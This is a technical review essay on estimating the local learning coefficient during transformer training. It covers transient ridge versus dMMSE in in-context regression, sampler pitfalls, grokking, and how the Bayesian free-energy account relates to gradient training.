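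Another of Cai's checks weakens the case for a geometric reading. At each sampled network, Cai subtracted the change in loss that the checkpoint's slope alone would predict, then recalculated the corrected variance. The late rise of 48 became an average fall of 65, with large differences between networks, and only two of the five still showed a rise. At the other radii, at most one did. Cai doesn't regard this as a clean measurement of curvature, because the predicted and remaining parts of the loss were strongly correlated. But the rise depends on how the calculation treats the slope, so Cai presents the method as a diagnostic tied to a chosen scale rather than an estimate of the LLC.

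Cai also acknowledges that the evidence comes from a single small architecture on one dataset, so we can't assume that the curves would have the same shape for regression transformers. The effect of the baseline, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any network whose loss is still falling.

### Checking a checkpoint estimate

These errors suggest a routine for anyone who estimates the LLC during training:

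1. **Measure the slope.** Compute the gradient norm at each checkpoint on a large fixed dataset, since batch noise inflates the squared norm. Convert it into an expected error, such as 73|g|² at the settings of Carroll and colleagues, and compare this with the size of the feature in the LLC curve. Compute the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian as well, because the gradient norm doesn't reveal a saddle.
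2. **Look at the sampled losses.** Plot each chain separately and mark the checkpoint's own loss. A chain that spends its time below that line has found a better network, even if the final estimate is positive.
3. **Vary the baseline.** From the same samples, calculate the estimate with the checkpoint's loss, the lowest loss on the path and the lowest loss on the final checkpoint's path. Add the corrected variance, which needs extra evaluations but no new chains.
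4. **Vary the localization.** The range has to include values at which the pull acts within the chain. With the step size of Carroll and colleagues, the pull takes about 40,000/γ steps to act, so γ has to be at least 40 to matter within 1,000 steps. Comparing 0.01 with 0.1 would show perfect stability and test nothing. Chains of several lengths are a useful addition, since a short chain is itself a form of localization.
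5. **Keep what survives.** Treat a rise, fall or difference between solutions as a finding only if it has the same direction under every baseline and localization strength, and is clearly larger than the expected slope error.

No trend between epochs 1, 40 and 100 in Cai's networks meets this demanding standard. One could reasonably relax it by excluding any baseline higher than a loss already known to exist nearby, if one decides to do so before looking at the trends. That would remove both path-based baselines at epoch 100 and leave the late rise as the best candidate, since it appears with the checkpoint's loss as the baseline and in the corrected variance. But the rise disappears in most of the networks once the slope's predicted contribution is subtracted, so I would not count it as a finding about complexity either.

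## What the estimates show in regression transformers

Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints during each training run and at the end. The estimates for the final networks, where errors from a sloping loss should be smallest, largely agree with the explanation of transient ridge. The estimates from earlier in training agree with it only for some values of M.

### The loss gap shrinks but stays large

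The explanation holds only if the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE shrinks as M grows. Carroll and colleagues computed the training loss of both formulas at each M and found that the gap does shrink. Their final networks came close to dMMSE's loss up to M = 128 and to ridge's loss from M = 362 onward.

The shrinking gap follows from the formulas alone, so it isn't evidence about how networks learn. The match between networks and formulas is more useful because it lets us calculate the gap for those networks.

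Before the first example, dMMSE's expected squared error is lower than ridge's by 8/M, which is 8 for one task and 0.06 for 128. But dMMSE gains much more over the next few predictions. Even with 362 tasks, it has usually identified the right one after four or five examples, while ridge needs about eight. By a rough calculation, the gap with 362 tasks, averaged over all 16 predictions, is above 0.5, or four times the noise variance.

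A squared-error gap of 0.5 equals a gap of 2 in negative log likelihood, which is large in the free-energy formula. Even if dMMSE's LLC were higher than ridge's by 1,000, the formula's two leading terms would favor dMMSE after about 4,200 labels. The M = 362 network trained on 2.5 billion labels and stayed at ridge. The losses move in the predicted direction, but they can't explain why transience stops where it does unless a label seen in training counts for far less than a sample in the formula.

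### dMMSE overtakes ridge in complexity

The main comparison uses the final networks to represent the two solutions. At high M, their LLC estimates approach that of the M = ∞ network, which is used as the ridge value. This is expected if the high-M networks reached similar ridge solutions.

At low M, dMMSE has a lower estimated local learning coefficient than ridge. The dMMSE estimate rises with M and crosses the ridge value around the onset of transience, at roughly M = 6 to 16.

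This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the result could easily have gone the other way.

The location of the crossing is less certain than the final order. The unconverged chains make the low-M estimates too low, so dMMSE's LLC may exceed ridge's at a smaller M than the plot shows. If the true crossing were at M = 2 or 4, where networks go straight to dMMSE, it would no longer match the onset of transience. The ridge value is also uncertain, because the estimates for all the networks fell late in training.

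The crossing is also consistent with accounts other than the Bayesian one. Turnbull and Simon treat ridge as a partly learned dMMSE, and a more complex dMMSE would fit their view too.

### The levelling-off above 32 tasks

The dMMSE estimate stops rising above M = 32. Carroll and colleagues call this surprising, because a network with more tasks to store should need more precisely set parameters. They suggest the trained networks may be incomplete approximations of dMMSE.

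If the LLC for dMMSE really is flat here, the explanation does not easily account for the timing of the switch. The turning step nearly triples between M = 46 and M = 64. With a constant LLC, only the shrinking loss gap could delay the switch, and the gap changes little between these two values.

Limited capacity seems an unlikely cause, because the network has 2.65 million parameters and a list of 128 tasks contains only 1,024 numbers. The final losses are also close to dMMSE's, although an average over all tasks could hide moderate errors on a few.

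The sampling settings suggest another cause, which Carroll and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose a network stores each task in eight parameters of its own, one for each coordinate. Changing one of them by z adds z² to the squared error on sequences from that task. Only one sequence in M comes from that task, so the training loss rises by z²/M, a curvature of 2/M. As M grows, the network has more of these parameters, and the loss curves less along each one.

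The M stored tasks add 4M to the LLC no matter how soft the directions are, but a chain of 4,000 steps mostly misses soft directions. The table applies the quadratic calculation from the discussion of sampler settings to this imaginary network.

| Task diversity M | Curvature of each direction | LLC from stored tasks | Estimate from a 4,000-step chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 16 | 15 |
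| 8 | 0.25 | 32 | 22 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 64 | 29 |
| 32 | 0.063 | 128 | 34 |
| 64 | 0.031 | 256 | 36 |
| 128 | 0.016 | 512 | 38 |

The estimate rises with M and then flattens at around 32 tasks, while the LLC keeps doubling. At high M, the number of directions grows in proportion to M and each one's contribution shrinks in proportion to 1/M, so the total approaches 39.

The agreement with the published levelling-off point is partly luck. If the directions were ten times as stiff, the estimates would flatten at about ten times as many tasks. Real networks also share parameters between tasks and need extra parameters to identify the current task. But some flattening should occur whenever a stored task affects only its own sequences, as most memorized information does.

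The diagnostics give this account some support. In the imaginary network with 128 tasks, the estimate would still climb from about 29 to 46 over the steps that the sampler keeps. The chains that Carroll and colleagues found still rising came from networks at the end of training on few tasks, which is where dMMSE networks occur.

Longer chains would test this explanation directly. With ten times as many steps, the imaginary network would give estimates of about 120 at M = 32, 200 at M = 64 and 270 at M = 128. If the estimates for the real networks stayed flat in longer chains, incomplete memorization or an efficient way of storing tasks would be more likely. If they separated, the true LLC gap between dMMSE and ridge would probably be larger than the published one, and the levelling-off would no longer count against the explanation. A fair test would also need longer chains on the ridge network,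 because it may have its own soft directions.

### No measurement above the threshold

The explanation holds at high M only if dMMSE has a much higher LLC than ridge. Carroll and colleagues couldn't test this because none of the high-M networks reached dMMSE.

Extrapolating from lower M can't supply the missing estimate, because the rise up to M = 32 suggests a very large LLC at M = 1,000, while the flat stretch suggests a value no higher than at M = 32. It would be more direct to train a network to copy the dMMSE formula's predictions at high M, then continue with ordinary training data and estimate the LLC once it settles. If the network couldn't copy the formula well enough to beat ridge, that would suggest that transience stops because of limited capacity.

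### Estimates over the course of training

The final networks may not be the ones that matter for transience. Carroll and colleagues could not directly isolate whatever solution guides a network while it is near ridge, so they estimated the LLC throughout every run and looked for changes near the turning step.

All the curves have an early plateau except those from runs with very small M. A network with a single task never has to use its context, which may be why it has no simpler stage at which to plateau. At high M, the curves follow the M = ∞ curve to the end of training.

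For some of the lower values of M in the transient range, the estimate spikes near the turning step. Carroll and colleagues interpret this as a move from an early, simple form of ridge to an early, complex form of dMMSE. For higher values in the range, the spike is weaker or missing, and the estimates are still above the M = ∞ curve but show no clear sign of a change of solution. In all the runs, the estimate also declines toward the end of training.

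Slope errors are unlikely to explain the spikes, because they lower the estimate. Temporary sharpening is a more plausible alternative to a real rise in the LLC. If the curvature in 100 directions rose from 0.1 to 1 during the transition, the estimate from chains of this length would rise by about 31 with no change in the LLC. Measuring the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, at checkpoints around the turning step would help distinguish sharpening from a real rise.

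The spike also doesn't quite fit the explanation. If dMMSE has the higher LLC, the estimate should rise after the turning step and stay high. Explaining the later fall requires a second process that lowers the estimate.

The raised estimates at higher M are weaker support than they appear. The last point on each curve comes from the same final network used in the main comparison, so its high value is not new evidence. The curves would add evidence if the gap from the M = ∞ run appeared at the turning step, because the move to dMMSE could not have caused a gap that appeared well before it.

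### Five stages with unlimited tasks

Hoogland and colleagues had already seen a late decline in their smaller M = ∞ network, whose tasks had four numbers instead of eight. They smoothed the LLC curve and divided training into stages at the points where it was briefly flat.

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What changed in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | It learned to predict about zero for every input |
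| 1,000 to 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | It learned to use the examples in its context |
| 40,000 to 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Weights in the final normalization layer began to collapse |
| 126,000 to 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The collapse spread to earlier layers |
| 320,000 to 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.6 | They found no significant change |

Zero is the best prediction for a network that ignores its context, because the tasks average to zero. With a finite list of tasks, the best context-free prediction instead uses the average of the list. In a separate set of networks trained at various finite M, Hoogland and colleagues found that every network came closer to this average-task prediction than to zero. This makes it plausible that the early plateau in Carroll and colleagues' curves is also a context-free stage.

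Most of the rise in the estimate happens in the second stage, as we would expect if learning to do regression takes many precisely set parameters. The estimate then falls by 56, a third of the total rise of 170, even though the loss continues to improve slightly. Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five seeds and found the same five stages each time, with more variation late in training.

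During the decline, the network also got worse at sequences with unusually large inputs. The original network kept improving on unusually large *tasks*, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of performance as occurring on those tasks.

### How collapsing weights could lower the estimate

Layer normalization rescales the activations and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. In the final normalization layer, a large fraction of the 64 weights went to zero. The prediction then depended on only a few dimensions, and many parameters that feed the other dimensions lost most of their effect on the output.

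No explicit regularization pushed the weights to zero, so Hoogland and colleagues attribute the collapse to a bias of the optimizer or the architecture toward simpler solutions. They also found that the embeddings, which turn inputs and positions into activations, came to use fewer dimensions, and that some attention heads settled into fixed patterns that did not depend on the content of the input.

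They offer the collapse only as a conjectured explanation for part of the decline, and a count of the weights supports that caution. The last feed-forward layer has 64 weights that write to each dimension. Making one dimension unreadable could lower the LLC by up to 1/2 for each of these weights, or 32 in total. At that rate, fewer than two collapsed dimensions would account for the observed fall of 56, yet many more collapsed. Most of those weights probably added little to the estimate before the collapse, since a rise of 170 corresponds to only 340 quadratic directions among 52,000 parameters. Layer normalization also uses every dimension when it computes the mean and variance of the activations, so an unreadable dimension still has some influence.

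Because the sampler depends on curvature, the estimate may also have fallen because the network's curvature fell, even if its LLC didn't. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. By these measures, curvature began to fall at around step 20,000, while the LLC estimate was still rising, and rose from around step 120,000, during the estimate's largest decline. This rules out a simple link between the two, though the trace mostly reflects the most curved directions and could miss a fall in curvature among the flatter ones.

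### A rise hidden in a decline

If the networks of Carroll and colleagues went through a similar collapse, each LLC curve combines a rise from the switch to dMMSE with a fall from the collapse. Suppose the switch adds 40 to the estimate and the collapse removes 56 over the same period. The curve then falls by 16, and the switch is not visible. If the switch happened well before the collapse, the curve would show a clear rise that later fades. This would explain why the spikes appear at lower M, where networks switch early, and disappear at higher M, where they switch late.

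Whether the timing fits depends on how we align the two training runs. Hoogland and colleagues observed a decline that started after about 10.2 million sequences. In the runs of Carroll and colleagues, the M = 64 network turned after 9.4 million sequences and the M = 90 network after 12.8 million, so a collapse at the same point would fall between them. But the two experiments increased the learning rate at different speeds. If we match the sum of the learning rates instead of the number of sequences, the collapse would begin only after the M = 128 network had turned, too late to hide any of the turns in the transient range.

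Carroll and colleagues infer the collapse by analogy and don't report measuring it in their own networks. The saved checkpoints contain the normalization weights, so a researcher could plot them without new training. The plots would show when the collapse happened in each network and whether it was smaller in networks that memorize tasks. A smaller collapse could keep a network's estimate above the M = ∞ curve for reasons other than the size of its task list.

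Preventing the collapse would be a stronger test, and Carroll and colleagues suggest it for future work. One way would be to hold the normalization weights at 1 throughout training. If rises then appeared at the turning steps for M = 64 to 128, the collapse would be a good explanation for the missing spikes, whereas smooth curves would be evidence against an LLC increase at the switch.

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that collapse may make a network less able to change, which could explain why networks with many tasks never leave ridge. The threshold does roughly coincide with the point where turning steps reach the general decline. If so, preventing the collapse should also raise the threshold.

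The missing spikes at higher M don't refute the explanation, because a known process could hide them. For the same reason, the curves at higher M don't support it. So far, only the spikes at lower M support the explanation, and temporary sharpening could also cause those.

### One seed and four architectures

The main series uses a single seed, so it can't show how much the crossing point or the height of a spike would vary between seeds. This matters more for the spikes, which appear at only some values of M, than for the final comparison, where the estimates follow a trend across many runs.

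Carroll and colleagues repeated the series with three smaller architectures. All have two layers, like the main network, but their internal activations have 128 or 256 dimensions instead of 512, and one has a single attention head per layer instead of four. In each architecture, the turning step increases with M across the transient range. The final losses and LLC estimates follow the same general pattern as in the main network, but the task diversity threshold is slightly lower in smaller networks.

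These runs make it unlikely that the final comparison depends on one lucky initialization, since networks of different sizes can't share starting parameters. They are weaker evidence about the spikes, because the curves over training are mostly similar across architectures but Carroll and colleagues note subtle differences. The smaller networks also don't address the weaknesses in the sampling, since a chain too short for soft directions can give the same misleading pattern at every size.

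The slightly lower thresholds suggest that capacity plays some role in ending transience, but probably a small one, since the smallest networks have roughly a sixteenth of the main network's parameters.

Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication or re-analysis of these LLC results. The closest related work is *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which also proposes a trade-off between loss and complexity and tests it on linear regression and other problems. It uses a fitted complexity penalty instead of LLC estimates. Across all its settings, transformers shifted from memorizing to generalizing as the number of tasks increased. This supports Carroll and colleagues' behavioral findings but does not test their complexity measurements.

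## The same measurement on other tasks

The regression results have not been replicated, so the closest evidence comes from other networks in which one solution replaces another during training. If transient ridge is one case of a general trade-off between loss and complexity, the LLC estimate should rise in these networks when a better-fitting solution replaces the earlier one.

### Toy autoencoders

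Chen and colleagues obtained the cleanest curves from the 18-parameter autoencoder whose Bayesian posterior moved from a pentagon to a hexagon at 600 to 700 samples. They also trained this network by stochastic gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 samples. They started the runs near a square, a solution with only four corners for the six inputs, to make changes of solution easier to catch, but only about a quarter of the 30 runs changed solution.

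In those runs the loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly and flattened again, and the LLC estimate jumped at each drop. Chen and colleagues call this pattern "opposing staircases". Another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior, settled at the same loss values. The first four rows of the table show one observed sequence of changes. The spare biases belong to inputs without their own corner.

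| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one inactive corner, both spare biases positive | 0.153 | Unknown | 4.1 |
| Square, one spare bias positive | 0.104 | Unknown | 5.8 |
| Pentagon, spare bias negative | 0.069 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Pentagon, spare bias positive | 0.062 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

Counting free parameters explains the difference between the two pentagons. A negative spare bias can take a range of values without affecting the loss, and its two weights can also move a little. A positive spare bias must equal 1/12, and its two weights must be zero. This fixes three more parameters, each of which adds 1/2 to the local learning coefficient.

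Chen and colleagues had to tune the sampler by hand. When they used the same settings for every checkpoint, chains that started at the most degenerate squares moved to solutions with lower loss and gave negative estimates. For the table, they chose a step size for each group of similar solutions and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The resulting estimates are 0.5 to 1.4 too high where the exact value is known, but they rise along the whole observed sequence.

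The changes go in the direction that the free-energy formula predicts, from high loss and low LLC to low loss and high LLC. The formula is worse at predicting which solution comes next. At 1,000 samples it favors the hexagon over the ordinary pentagon by about 1,700 to 1, yet Chen and colleagues never saw training move from that pentagon to the hexagon. They did see training move to the pentagon with a positive bias, which the formula disfavors by about 30 to 1 at the same sample size. They suggest that the hexagon may be too far away, or behind too high a barrier, for gradient descent to reach it often.

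### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC estimate in a language model with two layers of attention and about 3 million parameters. The model learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. They divided its training into stages the same way they did for their regression network.

| Training steps | LLC estimate | What the network learned |
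|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Rises | Which token tends to follow which (bigrams) |
| 900 to 6,500 | Rises | Common sequences of three or four tokens (n-grams), and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Falls | First-layer heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Rises | Second-layer heads learned to continue repeated sequences |
| After 17,000 | Too noisy to interpret | They found no significant change |

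The heads in the fourth stage are induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that came after it. For example, once the name Dursley has appeared in a passage, the network better predicts the later pieces of the name when it appears again.

The bigram predictor is the closest counterpart to the ridge solution. The network's predictions are most similar to bigram frequencies around step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two is only 0.3 nats above its lowest possible value, and they move away afterwards. As in regression, the network approaches a simple predictor and then shifts to one that fits the training data better, and the LLC estimate rises during the shift. Unlike the ridge solution, though, the bigram predictor is not more general than what replaces it, so the match with regression is only partial.

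The fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500 has no settled explanation. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may cause it. The sampler could also be responsible, because its chains had only 200 steps, a sampling strength of about 22 and a strong pull toward the checkpoint (γ = 100). For a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.09 to the estimate at this sampling strength and γ, instead of 0.5, so a drop in curvature alone could produce the fall. The first four stages appeared with all five random seeds, which makes chance an unlikely cause but doesn't rule out this kind of error from the sampler.

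### Restricting the estimate to some weights or some data

A single number for the whole network can't show which parts became simpler or more complex. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, extended the measurement so that it can. They split the parameters into a chosen part v, such as one attention head, and the rest, which they hold fixed. They also choose the data on which to compute the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings of v whose loss on that data is within ε of the checkpoint's. The refined LLC is

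−log₂ [ V(ε/2) / V(ε) ]

in the limit of small ε. This is the ordinary LLC if v is the whole network and the data is the training distribution. The estimator changes just as little: SGLD moves only the chosen weights, and the losses come from the chosen data.

Wang and colleagues applied it to the same two-layer language model. Estimates for different heads started out similar and then separated. When a clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shapes of their curves alone, the groups matched what the heads do. In the second layer, heads that carry out a simple procedure, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low estimates, and heads that had memorized many common token patterns ended with high ones. The explanation of transient ridge also requires the general method to be simpler than the memorized one, although in the language model both kinds of head coexist.

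Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher estimate on computer code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, disabling the head with the higher estimate on code did the most damage on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. This supports the reading that it had specialized in code-like patterns.

They also generated text with a one-layer transformer, which can predict only the simpler token patterns. LLC estimates on this text began to diverge from those on real text around the stage when the LLC fell. They interpret this as the network discarding some of what it had stored about simple patterns to make room for more complex ones. This is probably the best precedent for studying transience, because it tracks a solution as the network partly replaces it.

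### Using refined estimates on ridge and dMMSE

The same approach would suit the regression networks. A researcher could estimate the refined LLC at each checkpoint, once on sequences with new Gaussian tasks and once on sequences with the training tasks. If the network loses its ridge method after the turning step, the first estimate should fall while the second rises. If both stay high, the network has probably kept its ridge method alongside the memorized tasks, as Bernstein and colleagues' experiment with an edited network suggested.

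A dMMSE network is far from a minimum of the loss on new tasks, so the estimate would be too low or negative. One way to avoid this is to replace the labels with the checkpoint's own predictions, which gives the checkpoint a loss of zero, the lowest possible. The estimate would then measure how precisely the weights must be set to preserve the network's behavior on sequences from the new tasks. This isn't quite the quantity in the free-energy formula, but it would be comparable between checkpoints.

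Restricting the data could also help short chains measure the soft directions they miss. In the imaginary network with eight separate parameters for each of 128 training tasks, one task's parameters contribute only about 0.3 to an estimate on the full training distribution. On sequences from that task alone, their curvature is 128 times higher, and the same chain gives the correct contribution of 4. Comparing single-task estimates at 32 and 128 training tasks would therefore test whether the flat stretch in Carroll and colleagues' results comes from the sampler.

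Estimating the LLC over only some of the weights, called a refined LLC, would show where the change happens. The feed-forward layers are an obvious place to start, since Bernstein and colleagues made their edit in one of them. But the refined LLCs of a network's parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole network. In the two-weight network abx, trained to output x, each weight has a refined LLC of 1/2 at a = b = 1 when the other is fixed, and the LLC of the pair is also 1/2. If the correct output is 0 and both weights are 0, each weight has a refined LLC of 0, while the pair has an LLC of 1/2. So a head with a low estimate may still be essential to a method that several heads carry out together.

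Shirodkar's method could complement these estimates because it identifies the kind of degeneracy in a single direction. For example, a hidden unit is dead when all the weights into and out of it have shrunk to zero. With the common GELU activation, the loss is quartic along the direction that revives the unit, which contributes 1/4 to the LLC. The order of the loss doesn't depend on curvature, so the method could help show whether a falling estimate reflects new degeneracy or lower curvature around the same kind of minimum.

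A literature search found no study that has applied the refined LLC to ridge or dMMSE. One risk in doing so is that short chains can reverse the order of the estimates, and Wang and colleagues rely on that order, not on the values.

### When a simpler solution takes over

As well as the language model, a list-sorting transformer showed a fall in its LLC estimate during training. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* describes this one-layer network, which has two attention heads and sorts lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. Its LLC estimate rose quickly, then levelled off while both heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. The estimate fell later, when the heads divided the range between them. The training loss fell at the same time, but the loss on lists with more closely spaced numbers did not.

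This is hard to explain as a trade-off between loss and LLC. If the later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the two leading terms of the free energy favor it from the start, so they can't explain why the overlapping solution came first. Gradient descent may just find the overlapping solution more easily. Errors from a sloping loss probably didn't cause the fall in the LLC estimates, because they would mostly lower the earlier estimates, made when the network could still reduce its loss.

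Grokking is the better-known case of a simpler solution taking over. The network memorizes its training data first and learns the general rule later, the reverse of the order in transient ridge. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. The networks had 1,024 hidden units, each squaring its input, and the results are averages over 100 seeds. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately. The LLC estimate, calculated only from training data, rose and then fell while accuracy on unseen sums climbed.

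The theory allows for this when two solutions have nearly equal loss. Here both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the leading terms of the formula favor the solution with the lower LLC. A rise or fall in the estimated LLC therefore tests the formula only when we also know the difference in loss between the two solutions.

The training set in a grokking experiment has a fixed size n, so growth in n can't trigger the switch between solutions. Cullen and colleagues use the LLC only to explain which solution the posterior prefers, and attribute the timing of the switch to the optimizer. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) offers one possible mechanism. In the limit of small learning rates, it finds that the noise in SGLD pulls the parameters along the set of zero-loss solutions toward its more degenerate parts, and that the pull becomes extremely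 strong close to them. The theory covers smooth activations such as squaring, but not the widely used ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

Weight decay is another candidate. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) cites earlier evidence that it is the main cause of delayed generalization in modular addition. Cullen and colleagues used a small amount of weight decay and Carroll and colleagues used none, so the two kinds of experiment differ in more than the direction of the switch. In the sorting network, however, the estimate still fell when the researchers removed weight decay.

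### How strong the grokking evidence is

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC of each solution, but these don't predict the fall. For a prime p and K hidden units, the memorizing solution has an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2, and the generalizing solution has an LLC of K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the memorizing LLC is between 2,783 and 27,136, and the generalizing LLC is 80,896. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorizing formula covers only the second layer, with the first held frozen.

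The generalizing formula also assumes that all the hidden units do different things. If many were duplicates or inactive, the LLC would be lower, but the network would have to behave like one with fewer than about 344 units for its LLC to fall below even the upper memorizing value. In the experiments, the final estimate grew in proportion to the number of units. The claim that grokking lowers the LLC therefore depends on the measured curves.

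Those curves may partly reflect curvature. Cullen and colleagues found that the trace of the Hessian rose and fell together with the LLC estimate until the network had generalized. After that, the trace rose while the LLC estimate continued to fall. This later fall is therefore harder to attribute to curvature than the fall during the transition.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same addition problem with 40% of the possible sums, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of those networks before and after grokking, and found a weak relationship between the change in free energy and the logarithm of the delay. The hypothesis comes from the chemistry of reaction rates, where the delay depends on the height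 of the barrier between two states, but Lakkapragada had no way to measure that barrier. A similar test on 60 toy autoencoders was inconclusive because the trend changed sign with the method of detecting transitions.

Lakkapragada also mentions a side experiment on fitting sine waves, in which a large network that memorized had a lower LLC estimate than a small one that generalized. The two had different architectures, so this doesn't contradict the grokking results, but it shows that a low estimate doesn't guarantee a general solution.

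A simpler result from the same study may be the most useful for judging the regression work. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials and got LLC estimates below half the degree, with lower values when the inputs came from a narrower interval. The paper attributes this to extra degeneracy on a narrow interval. But two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so given enough data the exact LLC is half the number of coefficients, whatever the interval.

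Soft directions, along which the loss is nearly flat, explain the shortfall better. For evenly spread inputs, the curvature for the coefficient of x¹⁰ is about 0.095 on the interval from −1 to 1, but only 0.00000009 on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, which is too small for any practical sampling chain to detect. This is direct evidence, from a model with a known LLC, that low curvature can lead the sampler to underestimate complexity.

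### Other tasks with a transient solution

Singh and colleagues found that general solutions also appear and fade in classification. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) tried to reproduce this in a smaller version of the task, with five classes and 30 labeled examples in each context.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of K Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before it. The network can estimate the transition probabilities from the context, which works for any chain, or identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's memorized probabilities. The first method corresponds closely to ridge and the second to dMMSE, with K in the role of M. Earlier work had documented transient generalization in this setting.

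A literature search found no LLC curves for in-context classification or Markov chains. The search did not cover in-context modular arithmetic separately, so it could have missed a study on that task. As far as the search shows, the Bayesian explanation is untested on these tasks.

Markov chains would be a good first task to try, because the LLC's rise with diversity should be easier to detect. A chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities, whereas a regression task in the main experiments has eight numbers. If each stored number fixes one quadratic direction, an extra chain would add 45 to the LLC, compared with 4 for an extra regression task. Each chain would still affect only one training sequence in K, however, so short sampling runs could again miss much of the rise.

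Classification would test the explanation differently, because memorizing labels has at most a small advantage in loss over copying them. The trade-off could still explain why copying comes first, but only if memorizing has a higher LLC than copying, which nobody has checked.

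## Whether a Bayesian prediction should hold for gradient training

The free-energy formula compares how much posterior probability two regions hold. A network in training has only one parameter setting at a time, which Adam changes in small steps. Training may therefore never reach a region that holds nearly all the posterior mass. This happened in the toy autoencoders, where training never moved from the ordinary pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon had much higher posterior probability.

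Adam's update rule also has no equivalent of n. A posterior sharpens because it depends on every past sample. With the settings Carroll and colleagues used, Adam keeps a running average over roughly the last ten gradients and another over roughly the last thousand squared gradients. Older data affects training only through its effect on the current parameters.

Carroll and colleagues use the Bayesian formula only for qualitative predictions and don't claim that it applies directly to gradient training. They suggest that gradient training follows some unknown principle of "dynamic internal model selection", in which the loss and the LLC are leading factors. Levine lists the link to gradient descent as a central open question, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) calls it conjectural.

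### Degenerate minima slow gradient descent

One argument for a link comes from dynamical systems, where the degeneracy of a flat point is known to affect the paths that pass near it. The effect appears even with a single parameter. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a parameter on the loss w² halves its distance to the minimum every 0.35 units of time, wherever it starts. On the loss w⁴, halving the distance takes 37.5 units from w = 0.1 and 3,750 units from w = 0.01. The w⁴ minimum has the lower LLC, and gradient descent stays near it longer. A network might stay near the ridge solution for a long time for the same reason.

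But lingering near a solution is weak evidence that its LLC is low. The loss 0.01w² has a halving time of 35 units, and its LLC is still 1/2. Adam also weakens the slowdown, because it divides each gradient by a running measure of its size. If batch noise is small, Adam's steps stay about as large when the gradient shrinks, so it crosses the flat part of w⁴ almost as quickly as the steep part. If noise dominates, Adam behaves more like gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each parameter, and the slowdown returns.

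Levine proposes building the bridge in deep linear networks, because Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved their training exactly for suitable starting weights. These networks learn the components of their target one at a time, strongest first. The loss falls in steps, with a plateau near a saddle before each new component. A component of strength s has a learned coefficient a that follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

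where τ is a time constant. Starting from a small value a₀, it reaches half its final value at time (τ/2s) log(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.001, this takes 3.5τ for a component of strength 1 and 6.2τ for one of strength 0.5. With a₀ = 0.000001, the times are 6.9τ and 13.1τ.

The network moves from a simple, inaccurate solution to more complex and accurate ones, as the Bayesian account predicts. But the equation contains no sample size, because training follows the loss averaged over unlimited data, and the size of the initial weights sets the timing. So a network can trade simplicity for accuracy in stages without anything like a posterior driving it. Nobody has yet shown that a suitable version of the LLC rises from one plateau to the next, and even defining one at a saddle is part of the problem Levine poses.

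### Noise along a set of minima

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* provides the best mathematical link so far between the Bayesian prediction and gradient training, by deriving a pull toward degenerate solutions. The result applies to gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction and a learning rate so small that the parameters stay very close to the set of zero-loss solutions.

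The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. Away from the origin, the LLC is 1/2 on the w₂-axis and 1/4 on the w₁-axis, because the loss grows quadratically with distance from the w₂-axis but as the fourth power of distance from the w₁-axis.

Suppose the parameters start on the w₂-axis. Noise pushes them sideways, and the room for sideways movement is proportional to 1/w₂², so they have more room near the origin. Random motion tends to drift toward places with more room. Here the average drift is −2/w₂, which has size 2 at a distance of 1 from the origin and 200 at a distance of 0.01. The parameters reach the origin, cross to the w₁-axis and stay there. According to the theory, the same tendency exists for every real-analytic loss, as long as the parameters can reach the more degenerate solutions without leaving the set.

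This ties the LLC to a process that resembles training, and it needs no posterior over the whole parameter space. But it compares solutions of equal loss and always favors the one with the lower LLC. It might help explain why a network settles into a simple version of ridge, or why LLC estimates fall late in training. It can't explain the move to dMMSE, which is supposed to lower the loss but raise the LLC.

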